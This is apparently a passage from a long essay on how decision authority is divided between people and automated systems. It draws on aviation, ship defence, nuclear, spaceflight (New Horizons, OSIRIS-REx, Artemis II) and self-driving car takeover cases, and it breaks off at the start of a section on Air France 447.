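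Garmin's Autoland, an emergency system for light aircraft and business jets, usually has more time. If the pilot becomes incapacitated, it can choose an airport, communicate with air traffic control and land (Ryan, 2026, *PC-12 PRO Autoland Gains FAA, EASA Approval*). Someone on board can start it, or it can start itself when the pilot stops interacting with the aircraft. Regulators first certified it in 2020, and it is now available on more than 15 aircraft models (Walsh, 2026, *Garmin Autoland Tops 2,500 Aircraft*).

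Autoland was first used in a real emergency on 20 December 2025, when a Beechcraft King Air with two pilots and no passengers lost cabin pressure over Colorado. The system engaged automatically. The operating company's chief executive explained in BNT News' Bulgarian report *За първи път автопилот самостоятелно приземи самолет* that the pilots put on their oxygen masks and then decided to leave Autoland on. It chose a runway near Denver, announced that it would land in 19 minutes, and landed safely. The company said in a statement quoted in SlashGear's *First Emergency 'Autoland'* that the pilots were ready to take over if anything malfunctioned.

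The system acted first, but the pilots could cancel its decision at any time during the approach, so its mistake about their condition was fairly harmless. According to Dir.bg's *Автопилот за пръв път приземи самолет без човешка намеса*, the automatic radio message reported an incapacitated crew, although both pilots were conscious throughout. Controllers had been unable to reach them, so people on the ground were misinformed. A system that treats silence as incapacity should at least let a conscious crew correct the message easily.

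According to a Royal Australian Air Force note on the landing, trusted automation can leave people room to decide when seconds matter. Seconds mattered at first because a crew without oxygen soon loses the ability to think clearly. The pilots then had many minutes to decide whether to take back control, which is what made the arrangement attractive.

The landing is weak evidence that Autoland is reliable. Daleo (2026), in *More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland*, counts it as the only recorded real-world activation, and even a system that worked only one time in twenty could succeed on its first use. Confidence in Autoland therefore has to rest mainly on certification tests.

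The US Navy's Aegis ship-defence system lets people choose the default in advance. Inagaki describes three modes:

| Mode | Who acts | If the operator does nothing during an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | The operator controls everything | The ship does not fire |
| Automatic special | The system prepares the weapon, but the operator must press the fire button | The ship does not fire |
| Fully automated | The system carries out the ship's defence without the operator | The ship fires |

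The fully automated mode exists because an operator may not have time to complete the necessary actions before an incoming missile arrives. The ship and the threat can be identical in the last two modes, but if the operator does nothing, the system fires in one and not in the other. The most important human decision may therefore be the choice of mode, made before any missile appears. Whoever makes it has to weigh the danger of being too slow against the danger of firing at a friendly or civilian aircraft, and has more time to do so than the operator at the fire button.

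### Knowing when to intervene

A person with a veto still has to decide when to use it. Dekker and Woods, in *To Intervene or not to Intervene*, studied this problem in a proposed air traffic control system. Pilots would choose their own routes and keep their own distance from other aircraft, and controllers would step in only when something went wrong. This is management by exception, an idea that goes back to 1911, when Frederick Taylor advised factory managers to read only short summaries in which an assistant had pointed out the unusual results.

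Dekker and Woods showed four controllers, a pilot and a flight dispatcher a picture of a future radar screen. In the incident they describe, two streams of traffic crossed and one aircraft lost its radio just after reporting that it was starting to climb. Its altitude reporting had also failed, and its collision avoidance equipment might have failed too. Nobody could tell how high it was or where it would go.

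One controller wanted to control every incoming aircraft and keep them five miles apart. The others objected that a controller couldn't suddenly take on so many aircraft, and that the spacing might be twice what was needed. Having every crew announce its manoeuvres would have produced more messages than a busy controller could follow. Controlling only the leading aircraft might have steered them into the uncontrolled ones behind. A general warning seemed of little use when nobody knew what the silent aircraft would do. Eventually one controller suggested that the approaching pilots could see the silent aircraft better on their own displays, and the group effectively left the problem to them.

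Dekker and Woods call the controllers' position a double bind. If controllers intervene early, they have little evidence to justify the disruption, and they have to restrict many aircraft because they don't yet know which ones are in danger. If they wait, they have better evidence but must give detailed instructions while the situation is already getting worse.

An alarm that sounds when some measurement crosses a threshold moves the choice between intervening too early and too late to whoever sets the threshold. A computer can detect that two aircraft are converging, but judging whether the pilots are already dealing with it, which the controller needs to know, is harder. Learning from experience is also difficult. After a close call, controllers may intervene earlier, but then they never find out whether the intervention was necessary, and they may drift back to waiting.

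Dekker and Woods suggest that the machine should continuously report how much it is compensating to keep things normal, instead of giving no warning until it reaches its limit. An incident that Inagaki describes shows why this could help. In 1985, a Boeing 747 was cruising at 41,000 feet near San Francisco when its outer right engine failed. The autopilot held the aircraft against the sideways pull by lowering the left wing, while the pilots concentrated on the falling airspeed. When the captain disconnected the autopilot to fly by hand, the aircraft rolled over and dived. He regained control at 9,500 feet.

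The air traffic study used six people, still pictures and a hypothetical system. The participants had no time limit, so real controllers would probably find the problem harder. But a single controller with a settled procedure might do better than a group working with new rules. Dekker and Woods expect training to help only slightly, because it cannot make early evidence stronger or give late interventions more time. Their argument is most convincing where intervening early has serious drawbacks. On the test stand, by contrast, the operator can let the computer stop the engine on weak evidence, since stopping usually leads only to a repeated test.

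### When people override the machine

On 29 July 1985, the Space Shuttle Challenger was almost six minutes into mission STS-51-F when its computers shut down the centre engine. Two failed temperature sensors had wrongly indicated that it was overheating. A little over two minutes later, a sensor of the same kind failed on the right engine, and the reading from the remaining one was close to the shutdown limit. Jenny Howard, the engineer monitoring the engines at Mission Control, recommended that the crew block further automatic shutdowns. The crew did so, and the Shuttle reached a lower orbit than planned and completed its mission. Losing a second engine could have forced a dangerous abort and perhaps killed the crew.

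At the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in March 1979, operators made an accident much worse by overriding an automatic safety system. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water escaped from the reactor system. Emergency pumps started automatically, but the operators cut back their flow within minutes. They thought the valve had closed because of a misleading panel light, and an instrument appeared to show that the system held too much water. About half the core melted. The presidential commission on the accident concluded that it would have been relatively minor if the operators had left the emergency cooling on.

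Letting people start a protective action but not block one, which suits uncrewed rockets, would probably have prevented the meltdown at Three Mile Island. But it would also have stopped the Shuttle crew from protecting their remaining engines. Shutting down a healthy engine during ascent is dangerous, whereas a little too much cooling water is usually a smaller problem than too little. Where a protective action can itself cause a disaster, someone should be able to block it, preferably after checking evidence that the computer does not use. Howard had reason to doubt the readings because similar sensors on another engine had recently failed. The operators at Three Mile Island relied on misleading instruments.

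An override also has to work the way people expect. At Nagoya, Japan, in 1994, the pilot of an Airbus A300 accidentally commanded the autopilot to abandon the landing and climb. He knew which mode it was in but did not cancel it correctly, and tried to push the nose down and land. According to Inagaki, the autopilot treated the pilot's push as a disturbance and countered it with a stronger command to climb. The aircraft stalled and crashed, killing 264 people. The pilot had the authority to override the autopilot, but not by pushing on the controls, which was the most natural action in an emergency. Pushing that hard should probably have disconnected the autopilot, or at least triggered an unmistakable warning that the pilot and autopilot were working against each other.

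On 1 July 2002, an air traffic controller told the crew of a Tupolev airliner over Überlingen, Germany, to descend, while their collision avoidance system (TCAS) told them to climb. The crew followed the controller. A Boeing 757 cargo plane also descended, as its own TCAS advised, and the two aircraft collided, killing all 71 people on board.

The case is weaker evidence against human judgment in general than it may seem, because the crew had only seconds to choose between a human's instruction and a machine's. But it does show a problem with treating TCAS as ordinary advice. The systems on the two aircraft coordinate so that one climbs while the other descends, and a pilot who does the opposite of the advice undermines the coordination the other crew is relying on. International rules now direct pilots to follow TCAS when it conflicts with a controller's instruction. The rules leave room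 for the pilot's judgment but settle beforehand which instruction has priority.

### What a human approval is worth

Keeping a human in the decision may change very little if she nearly always agrees with the machine. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, propose a way to measure her causal responsibility, meaning her share in determining what happens. This is different from being answerable for the result.

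The measure uses entropy, the uncertainty of an outcome in bits. A choice that is equally likely to be "go" or "stop" has an entropy of 1 bit, and a completely predictable choice has none. If *X* is the human's choice and *Y* the machine's recommendation, her share is

*H*(*X* | *Y*) / *H*(*X*) = [*H*(*X*, *Y*) − *H*(*Y*)] / *H*(*X*).

The top of the first fraction is the uncertainty that remains about her choice once the recommendation is known.

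Suppose a machine recommends "go" half the time and "stop" half the time, and an operator follows nine out of ten recommendations of each kind. Her choices and the recommendations each have an entropy of 1 bit, and together they have 1.47 bits. Subtracting the 1 bit for the recommendations leaves 0.47 bits, so her share is 47 per cent of the entropy of her choices. If she follows 98 out of 100 recommendations of each kind, her share falls to 14 per cent. It is zero if she always follows the machine and 100 per cent if she ignores it completely.

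Douer and Meyer apply this to a weapon that detects and classifies targets but leaves the final choice to a human. They assume that she is rational, knows how good the machine is and shares its designers' values. If the machine's sensitivity (its ability to tell real targets from false ones) is more than twice hers, her share is below 20 per cent. If it is more than three times hers, her share is close to zero. Her share rises again if her values differ greatly from the designers', because she then has a reason to disagree even with an accurate machine.

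In this model, approval and veto can give the operator the same share, since she makes the final choice in both. This is true only because the model leaves out time. On the test stand, the two arrangements have very different effects when an operator cannot answer within the deadline.

Douer and Meyer (2019) also tested the measure on people in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*. They asked 60 students to sort products into sound and defective ones by the length of a rectangle on a screen. An automatic classifier also labelled each product. The task was easy for half the students and hard for the others, and every student worked with two classifiers, one right 87 per cent of the time and the other 69 per cent.

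| Student's task | Classifier | Predicted human share | Measured human share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | Poor | 69% | 77% |
| Hard | Accurate | 12% | 46% |
| Easy | Poor | 87% | 85% |
| Easy | Accurate | 47% | 60% |

The gap is largest for students who had a hard task and an accurate classifier. They contributed nearly four times as much as a rational person would have, which made their decisions worse. They would have done better to ignore the rectangle and follow the classifier every time. Sorting rectangles is very different from approving a missile launch, but the result shows that decisions can get worse when the human contributes more.

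The measure can also understate a human's contribution. If an operator rejects only one recommendation in a thousand, her share in the example above is about 1 per cent, even if that rejection prevents a catastrophe, whereas an operator who decides by tossing a coin has a share of 100 per cent. The measure can identify approvals that are a mere formality, but it cannot show whether an approval makes the system safer. To judge that, designers need to know how often the human is right when she disagrees with the system and how much harm each kind of error does.

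Official policies often leave this question open. Douer and Meyer cite a US Defense Department requirement that commanders and operators exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force, and a British policy that weapons always remain under human control. A weapon could comply with both policies even if its operator contributed almost nothing.

Amy Pritchett, who heads aerospace engineering at Penn State University, criticised a similar mismatch in civil aviation in a conference talk reported by Aerospace America (2026). Under US rules, the pilot in command, including a remote pilot, can delegate authority to an automated system and take it back, but remains responsible for the safety of the flight. People are bad at watching for subtle problems, but current designs, she argued, let the automation act freely and rely on the pilot to notice such problems and take over at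 once, often in situations that pilots rarely practise.

Pritchett wants to keep the pilot. She noted that technical malfunctions occur on roughly a fifth of normal airline flights, and that crews usually deal with them as part of their routine work. She proposes giving people more to do than watch, and building automation that explains its actions and asks for help before it reaches its limits. Asking for help in time is hard because the system has to recognise that it can't handle the situation, and a request made two seconds before the deadline is of little use.

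There is a good case for keeping a human approver, even one who rarely changes the outcome and is no better than the machine at classification. Courts and victims then have a named person who must explain the decision. Because she will have to explain it, she has a reason to demand better tests and to refuse when the evidence is poor. She can also refuse an action that is lawful under the written criteria but plainly wrong in the circumstances.

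They depend on the operator being able to refuse. Douer and Meyer point out that a human in the loop can become a "moral crumple zone", who takes the blame for a failure she could not have prevented. If an operator has two seconds to decide and no independent information, naming her as responsible gives the public someone to blame but gives her no real control, and it may protect the people who designed the arrangement.

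Approval would be fairer if it were attached to a decision that someone had time to make. Inagaki argues that automation may take life-saving action in an emergency without an instruction if the operator approved such actions beforehand. A pilot could accept Auto-GCAS before a flight, and a ship's captain could be responsible for choosing the fully automated mode. Wayne Monteith took the same view of his approval of the autonomous destruct system. Before approving a system, a person needs to see how often it makes each kind of error and what it will do if nobody answers, and must be free to keep it switched off.

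## Recovery after an anomaly

An anomaly is any behaviour of a system that its operators did not expect. It may come from a broken part, a mistake in the commands or something harmless, and at first nobody may know which. Stopping is then only the first step, because someone still has to find out what happened and get the system working again. Recovery involves four decisions:

1. how to contain the damage, for example by closing a valve or switching to a backup computer;
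2. what caused the anomaly, or at least when an explanation is good enough to act on;
3. which repair to make;
4. when to resume normal work.

The decisions involved in recovering from an anomaly have different time limits. If a spacecraft's fuel valve leaks, for example, onboard software may have to close a second valve within seconds. Engineers might then take a week to find the cause, a review board might choose between two repairs, and the head of the mission might decide when to resume. A single person or system making all four decisions would probably contain the leak too late or diagnose it too hastily.

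### Safe states and their limits

Containment usually means putting the system into a safe state, where it can wait for help without the danger increasing. For example, a rover can stop driving, and a spacecraft cruising between planets can suspend its experiments and point its antenna at Earth.

Many safe states are safe only for a while. Suppose a rover covered in dust uses 30 watts while it waits, but its solar panels supply only 20. With 600 watt-hours in its battery, it can wait for 60 hours. If engineers need four days to diagnose the fault, the rover must switch off more equipment, or the engineers must act before they fully understand the problem.

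A state can also be safe for the vehicle but not for its mission. In July 2015, NASA's New Horizons spacecraft was approaching Pluto at over 750,000 miles (1.2 million km) a day, according to *How NASA's Mission to Pluto Was Nearly Lost*, a Nautilus extract from a book by mission leader Alan Stern and astrobiologist David Grinspoon. If New Horizons had waited for instructions, it would not have been damaged, but it would have flown past Pluto without collecting the data it was sent for.

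Like a re-entering capsule, a lander has no safe state until it reaches the ground. Engineers call a system fail-safe if it can respond to a fault by stopping, and fail-operational if it has to keep working through the fault. A fail-operational system needs spare equipment that can take over in time. NASA requires space systems to tolerate at least one failure without a catastrophe. Engineers cannot duplicate everything, so for hazards such as a burst pressure vessel, NASA accepts designs that rely on a margin of strength instead.

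### How fault protection works

Fault protection is onboard logic that detects a fault and responds without outside instructions. NASA's *Fault Management Handbook* (2012), a draft guide for engineers, treats it as part of a wider discipline that also includes people and procedures on the ground. The onboard part typically works in four steps.

1. Monitors compare measurements, such as a temperature or a battery voltage, with set limits. Some monitors check for a missing signal. A working computer sends out a regular "heartbeat", for example, and its absence suggests that the computer has failed.
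2. A persistence counter does the same job as the persistence time in a flight-termination rule, but counts successive bad readings.
3. The software chooses from a ranked list of responses. It may first reset a component, then switch to a backup, and enter safe mode only if neither works. If there are several faults, it deals with the most urgent first.
4. Safe mode suspends the planned activities, keeps the spacecraft powered and in communication, and waits for instructions.

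The counter matters because a spacecraft takes so many readings. Suppose a monitor takes one reading a second, and 1 in 1,000 is wrong by chance. If a single bad reading triggered the response, it would cause over 30,000 false responses a year. Requiring three in a row reduces this to about one every 32 years and delays the response by only two seconds. But this assumes the errors are independent. A broken sensor that gives the same wrong reading every second will trigger the response however many readings the counter requires, so engineers also need a second sensor to compare it with.

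*Reliability Engineering and Fault Management to Create Resilient Space Systems* (2019) describes a spacecraft whose designers worked out how each part could fail, how each failure would affect the spacecraft and the mission, and how severe it would be. They relied heavily on this analysis to design the responses. Designers therefore make much of the decision about containment years before a fault occurs.

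*The New Horizons Spacecraft* (Hersman, Rogers and colleagues, 2023) reports that the spacecraft's main computer ran about 170 such rules. A failed computer may not detect its own failure, so the power distribution unit also monitored the computers and could switch between them.

### Events that cannot be repeated

Safe mode can be the wrong response during an event that happens only once. To go into orbit around a planet, a spacecraft has to fire its engine at the right moment and slow down enough that it doesn't fly past. Suppose a spacecraft arriving at Mars must fire its engine for 30 minutes and can tolerate an interruption of up to 5 minutes. It could still reach orbit after a 2-minute computer reset, but not after a safe mode that waits for instructions from Earth, because a message and its reply take more than 5 minutes even when the planets are closest.

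Engineers therefore change the fault protection for such events. They may widen a monitor's limits, require more bad readings, or disable any response that would stop the engine. They can also keep the backup computer running so that it can continue the burn. If stopping is certain to lose the mission, continuing through a suspected fault is better as long as it has some chance of success and endangers nothing else. A crew on board would change the calculation, and so would a second destination the spacecraft could still visit after missing the first.

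New Horizons handled faults differently during cruise and flyby. Rogers and Flanigan explain in *New Horizons Encounter Rehearsal Planning and Execution* that a serious fault during cruise would suspend the planned commands and put the spacecraft into safe mode, where it would wait for people to intervene. In the "encounter" mode used near Pluto, the software would deal with the fault while the planned commands continued. Hersman and colleagues write that the spacecraft could not enter safe mode until it left encounter mode, either on command or when a preset time ran out.

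The recovery time determined when encounter mode had to begin. Bowman (2023), in *New Horizons Mission Operations and Encounter Planning*, writes that her team expected to need about four days to recover from an unfamiliar fault, because a signal took almost nine hours to reach Pluto and return. Most of the required observations began three days before the closest approach, so the team started the flyby commands and encounter mode seven days before it. The team would have enough time to recover if the spacecraft entered safe mode just before that start, but might not if it did so later.

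The mission's scientists also scheduled each of the most important observations twice, far enough apart that one computer reset could not spoil both. A reset in encounter mode would take about seven minutes, according to briefing notes in The Planetary Society's *New Horizons "back in action" after safe mode event*.

### New Horizons: three days to recover

On 4 July 2015, ten days before the closest approach, New Horizons lost contact with Earth. Encounter mode was due to start three days later, so the cruise rules still applied. Bowman, who managed the mission's operations, gives this timeline, in US Eastern time:

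| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 4 July, 1:54 pm | Controllers lose contact |
| 3:11 pm | Contact returns, with the backup computer in charge and the spacecraft in safe mode |
| 4:00 pm | The anomaly review board meets |
| About 10:30 pm | The mission's stakeholders approve a detailed recovery plan |
| 5 July, 3:40 am | Controllers send the first recovery commands |
| 4:00 pm | The board meets for the third time, and the team decides to return to the original computer |
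| 6 July, 2:43 am | The spacecraft confirms the switch |
| About 9:30 am | The team confirms the last steps needed before the flyby commands |
| 7 July, about midday | The flyby commands start on schedule |

The main computer was compressing old images while storing the flyby commands in permanent memory, and it could not keep up with both. When its heartbeat signal stopped, the software contained the problem by switching control to the backup computer, without any human decision.

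Engineers had a likely diagnosis before they regained contact. Data sent just before the silence showed that the computer had been doing two demanding jobs. Brian Bauer, who had programmed the automatic recovery, told Bowman that if the computer had been overloaded, the backup would send a signal after 60 to 90 minutes. According to the times Bowman gave, it came after 77 minutes. NASA later blamed a timing flaw in the commands and concluded that neither the hardware nor the software had failed. Bauer's prediction let the team test his explanation quickly, which is one reason they could start planning the repair so soon.

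To choose the repair, the team divided the remaining time into periods long enough for a signal to travel to the spacecraft and back. After allowing for tests and other work, they had time for four of these exchanges. They planned to use three and keep one in reserve. The first restored normal communications, which were about 100 times faster than in safe mode. The second returned control to the original computer, which nobody had ever done in flight. The third restored the files for the flyby.

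The team tested the commands on a simulator before sending them. Engineers had built a second simulator from leftover parts in 2008, and Nautilus reports that testing on only one would have added days to the recovery. Accounts differ on how close the team came to the deadline. In Bowman's timeline, the spacecraft was ready about a day early, while Nautilus describes people reloading files until about four hours before the start. Either way, preparations made years earlier helped people keep control of the decision about the repair.

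The fourth decision was when to resume observations. The spacecraft left safe mode on 5 July, but science did not resume until 7 July. Stern told SpaceNews that waiting was his own "command decision" and that the team agreed with it. Bowman had asked whether she should also try to rescue the observations planned for those three days, and he told her to concentrate on the flyby.

The mission lost almost three days of planned activity but none of its required observations. Nautilus reports that later observations were better than all the lost ones except for a final search for undiscovered moons, which would have been several times more sensitive than the previous search. Stern had to weigh the loss of that search against the danger of distracting a team with no time for mistakes. A fault-protection rule could hardly have made this choice, because the choice depended on what the scientists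 valued and how much the team could handle.

During the flyby, New Horizons was out of contact for almost 22 hours. The team had rehearsed the closest part on the spacecraft in 2012 and most of the nine-day sequence in 2013. In the last two days before closest approach, the spacecraft sent home a sample of the best data from each instrument in case it did not survive. Vatican Observatory reports that, according to Bowman, none of the autonomy rules fired. The flyby succeeded, but it did not test whether encounter mode could bring the spacecraft through a real fault.

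### OSIRIS-REx: a descent the spacecraft could abandon

NASA's OSIRIS-REx mission divided authority differently. On 20 October 2020, the spacecraft touched the asteroid Bennu for a few seconds to collect a sample. The surface was much rockier than scientists had expected. Engineers had planned for a landing area 25 metres in radius, but the largest hazard-free areas had a radius of no more than 8 metres.

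The team at Lockheed Martin in Colorado gave the "go" by sending OSIRIS-REx the final command to begin (NASA, 2020). After that, the spacecraft could abandon the attempt without their approval. It compared images of the surface with a stored catalogue of landmarks to work out where it was, and predicted where it would touch down. According to SciTechDaily, it would abandon the descent if it left the permitted path or if the predicted contact point was in a hazardous area. It checked the predicted contact point 5 metres above the surface, about a minute before contact, according to OSIRIS-REx's *TAG Technical Poster* (2020). A message could not have reached Earth and brought back an answer in that time.

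People still decided what counted as hazardous. NASA explains that team members on the ground drew the hazard maps the system used. The spacecraft could also have tried again after abandoning the descent, so the designers could let it stop when it predicted danger, without waiting for proof.

The number of attempts left should affect how readily a system stops, even when the map and the prediction are the same. Suppose losing the spacecraft counts as a loss of 100 units and abandoning one attempt as a loss of 2. The system should then abandon the descent if the chance of a disastrous contact is above 2 per cent. On the last possible attempt, giving up would lose the sample. If that counts as a loss of 40 units, the system should continue unless the chance of disaster is above 40 per cent.

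*Contact with Bennu! Flight Performance Versus Prediction of OSIRIS-REx TAG Sample Collection* (2022) reports that OSIRIS-REx reached the site within 1 metre of the target and collected a sample on its first attempt. Because the spacecraft did not need to abandon its descent, the descent could test the system only for false stops, as with a shadow flight on a good rocket.

### Out of contact, and back again

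Crewed spacecraft also have to work without contact with the ground. Artemis II, which carried four astronauts around the Moon in April 2026, lost contact with Earth several times, for different reasons. It briefly lost communication about 51 minutes after launch, with no effect on the crew or the mission, according to Starlust's *Artemis II*. NASA reports that it lost contact behind the Moon at 6:44 pm Eastern time on 6 April. Four days later, hot gas around the capsule interrupted communications during re-entry.

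Controllers had prepared for the loss of contact behind the Moon and told the crew six minutes beforehand that it was coming. Starlust's *'I said a little prayer'* quotes the pilot, Victor Glover, as later saying that he spent part of it recording observations of the Moon's far side. If a fault had appeared then, the astronauts could have diagnosed it and acted without Houston. A fault during re-entry would have left them far less time and no option of waiting for contact to return. Since nothing serious went wrong during any of the gaps in contact, the flight is evidence that a crewed vehicle can work normally without contact with the ground, but not that it can recover from a serious fault alone.

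Regaining contact can also cause problems. Eurasia Review warns that the first command to arrive may no longer be correct by the time the spacecraft receives it.

Commands to a hypothetical Mars rover take 15 minutes to arrive. At noon, the rover is facing north across flat ground, and controllers send the command "drive forward 20 metres". Five minutes later, the rover detects a fault in its power supply and turns east so that its solar panels catch more light. When the command arrives at 12:15, following it would take the rover over a steep slope 10 metres to the east.

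Eurasia Review proposes that spacecraft and controllers compare their records before any new command with serious consequences takes effect. They would establish which commands the spacecraft had carried out or rejected, its current configuration, which permissions had expired, and whether older instructions conflicted with what it had since done on its own. A communication system that discards old messages is not enough, because a command can become wrong long before it expires, as in the example, where the command is only 15 minutes old.

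Operators could attach conditions to each command. An order to drive, for example, could require the rover to face within 5 degrees of north and to have had no fault since its last report. If either condition were not met, the rover would refuse the order, send its new position and wait at least half an hour for another. That delay is a small loss for a rover but could be a disaster for a spacecraft about to miss a vital manoeuvre, so the conditions should cover only what could make the particular command dangerous. For example, an order to switch off an overheating radio should not fail because the spacecraft has turned.

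By the time New Horizons resumed contact, it had switched computers, which reversed the polarisation of the radio signals it needed to receive commands. Its controllers had to account for this before they could repair anything.

### Should resuming require human approval?

A simple rule for dividing authority would be to let the system contain an anomaly automatically but resume only with human approval. There is a good case for this because containment is often urgent, while a system in a safe state can usually wait. Resuming without understanding the cause may also repeat the fault. If New Horizons had resumed its schedule by itself and tried to run the same two jobs at once, it might well have overloaded its computer again.

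Suppose a machine can resume at once, with a 10 per cent chance that the fault returns and does 100 units of harm. If people instead investigate for three days, the chance falls to 1 per cent. This reduces the expected harm from 10 units to 1, so the investigation is worthwhile if each day of waiting does less than 3 units of harm. A day's delay may do very little harm to the mission of a rover with years of work ahead, but for a spacecraft about to pass Pluto, it may do more harm than the fault.

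The rule therefore fails when waiting would lose the mission. If a New Horizons computer had reset itself during the closest approach, it would have had to resume work within minutes, but even an immediate reply from Earth would have taken almost nine hours. Resumption was therefore automatic in encounter mode. People had approved this in advance, when they had time to write and rehearse the rules. The preset time limit would also end the permission even if the spacecraft missed the command to leave encounter mode.

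Automatic containment can also fail. According to Nautilus, the change of computer on 4 July erased the flyby commands from the main computer, along with supporting files that the team had been loading since December. This turned an overload into a three-day emergency. It is unclear whether the computer would have caught up if the software had not intervened, and a computer that had really failed would have needed replacing. But the response was designed to protect the spacecraft, and it did much less to protect the flyby preparations. The permanent copy of the commands was meant to survive this kind of reset, but the computer was still saving it when the overload occurred. The false engine shutdown on the Space Shuttle flight of July 1985 was a more dangerous failure of the same kind.

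Designers can reduce this danger by checking what each response would destroy or interrupt in each phase of the mission. They can also delay a drastic response when a fault is developing slowly, or have the software save important files first. Automatic containment is still needed where people would act too late.

Human approval also carries risks. The timing flaw on New Horizons was in commands that people had written and tested, and NASA attributes another of the spacecraft's safe modes, which lasted just over 24 hours, to an error in loading commands. Tired people in a hurry can make such mistakes during a recovery too. Bowman's team followed a review process it had used for earlier anomalies, kept outsiders away from the detailed work, and set up places to rest when people would not take their planned breaks. An approval from people who had gone several nights without sleep and had no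 simulator would deserve much less confidence.

A better rule would require human approval to resume when the system can wait safely. When it can't, the rule would let it resume only within limits that people have approved and tested in advance. Eurasia Review gives the example of a rover that loses track of its position. If the rover reliably determines its position again through approved checks, it can continue along its approved route, because it is still carrying out the original instructions. Driving into an area that nobody has checked for hazards, or using its emergency power reserve, may need a new decision from Earth.

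## Handing a decision from one decider to another

A handoff is the transfer of a decision or task from one decider to another. It can go from a machine to a human, from a human to a machine, or between two humans. For example, a rover that reaches the edge of the area it is allowed to cross on its own has to hand the next decision to someone on Earth. Authority can transfer instantly, when someone presses a button or says a word, but the new decider needs longer to understand the situation. Until then, they have authority over a situation they may badly misread.

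### What has to pass across

The handoff needs to include the current state, what the previous decider has already tried, how much time is left, what that decider expected to happen next, and who holds authority now.

Suppose an automated ferry loses an engine near a harbour wall and alerts a supervisor on shore. A bad message would be "Propulsion fault. Manual control required." She can't tell whether she has ten seconds or ten minutes. She may waste them restarting an engine that the system has already tried to restart, and she doesn't know whether the ferry is still steering itself. A better message would be:

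> The port engine stopped at 14:02 for an unknown reason, and two restarts failed. The ferry is drifting towards the harbour wall and is on course to hit it at 14:08. The anchor takes 2 minutes to hold, so the plan is to drop it at 14:06. The autopilot keeps control until you press Accept.

This message includes the default action, so she knows that the ferry will anchor if she does nothing. But it doesn't specify whether the anchor will drop at 14:06 if she accepts control and then hesitates.

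Confusion about who is doing what can arise even when nobody intends a handoff. Inagaki gives the example of a car whose cruise control keeps a set distance from the car ahead. When a third car cuts in, the driver may assume the system has detected it and leave the braking to the system, which is still following the original car. A display showing which car the system is following would help more than a warning afterwards.

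The better ferry message has 39 words and takes about ten seconds to read. That is fine for a ferry with four minutes to spare, but a driver may have less than ten seconds to take over a car.

### Handing a car back to its driver

In a typical takeover experiment, a participant sits in a driving simulator and reads or plays a game while the car drives itself. The car then approaches something it can't handle and signals the participant to take over. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviews 100 articles on such handoffs. It measures takeover time from the request to the driver's first conscious input, which researchers usually identify as turning the wheel by more than 2 degrees or pressing the brake pedal more than 10 per cent of the way.

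One analysis in the review covers 520 cases from earlier research. The average takeover time was 2.72 seconds, but the averages of individual studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Within studies, most drivers tend to respond fairly quickly while a few take far longer. Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles*, found that drivers occupied with another task responded more slowly and less consistently. Their 26 drivers, travelling at a simulated 70 mph with no emergency ahead, took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to take over, according to Eureka Magazine's *Takeover time in driverless cars crucial to safety*. Some may have felt no need to hurry.

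Touching the controls is a poor sign that a driver understands the traffic. Liang and colleagues note that the time people need to get physically ready hardly changes between scenarios, perhaps because the movement is largely a reflex. *Minimum time to situation awareness in scenarios involving transfer of control* describes a simulator experiment in which some drivers controlled the car throughout, while others took over 4, 6, 8 or 12 seconds before reaching a place where a hazard might be hidden. Those who had driven throughout detected nearly 40 per cent more hazards than those with 4 seconds. Drivers who took over needed at least 8 seconds to anticipate hazards as well as those who had driven throughout. In a similar experiment, drivers who had been playing a tablet game looked towards only 29 per cent of the hidden hazards after a 4-second warning and 47 per cent after a 6-second one.

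The warning that produces the fastest reaction may be too short. *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* reports that drivers in one earlier study reacted fastest with 3 seconds' warning but most safely with 7, and that drivers in another understood the situation best with 16 to 30 seconds. The request to take over can itself distract drivers. In *Driver Visual Attention Before and After Take-Over Requests During Automated Driving*, Pipkorn, Dozza and Tivesten (2022) studied 30 people on public roads and found that the request drew their eyes away from the road to the instrument panel. Putting the request where the driver needs to look, for example by projecting it onto the windscreen, might avoid this.

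Researchers often give distracted drivers 7 seconds to take over from an automated car. Lu, Happee and de Winter (2020) cite research in which visually distracted drivers needed about that long just to regain awareness of the situation, which would leave no time to act on it. Liang and colleagues propose that the car should predict how long each driver will need and add a buffer. In the studies they compared, the recommended warning times were on average 6 seconds longer than the average takeover time of 2.65 seconds. However, a driver who sees no reason for a very early request may take it for a false alarm and ignore it. The review's advice also relies heavily on simulator studies, in which takeover times can differ substantially from those in real cars.

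Some cars on the road give the driver far less time to take over. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* describes tests in which two vehicles issued a takeover request only about half a second before they left their lane. A driver who was reading could not respond in that time. If the driver is supposed to watch the road throughout, the request is a last reminder to take over, which they should already have done.

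United Nations Regulation No. 157, which covers automated lane-keeping systems, specifies what the car does by default if the driver is too slow to take over. The car must keep driving after it asks her to take over. If she doesn't, it begins a "minimum risk manoeuvre", usually slowing to a stop. It must normally wait at least ten seconds after the request, but may begin at once after a severe failure. The car must also monitor whether the driver is available, to detect if she leaves her seat or falls asleep.

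Ten seconds is enough for the average takeover time plus the 6-second buffer, but a driver who takes 8 seconds to respond has only 2 left before the automatic stop can begin. The regulation protects this driver reasonably well because the car doesn't depend on her to avoid a crash. It gives less protection to a driver who takes the wheel after 2 seconds without understanding the traffic, because her quick response cancels the automatic stop. A car could reduce this danger by continuing to assist with braking for a while after she takes over.

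### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris when its autopilot disconnected over the Atlantic. The aircraft hit the water less than four and a half minutes later, killing all 228 people on board. According to the 2012 final report of the BEA, the French accident investigation bureau, ice crystals had blocked the probes that measure airspeed. Without consistent speed readings, the autopilot could not stay engaged, and the flight controls lost some of their protection against a stall.

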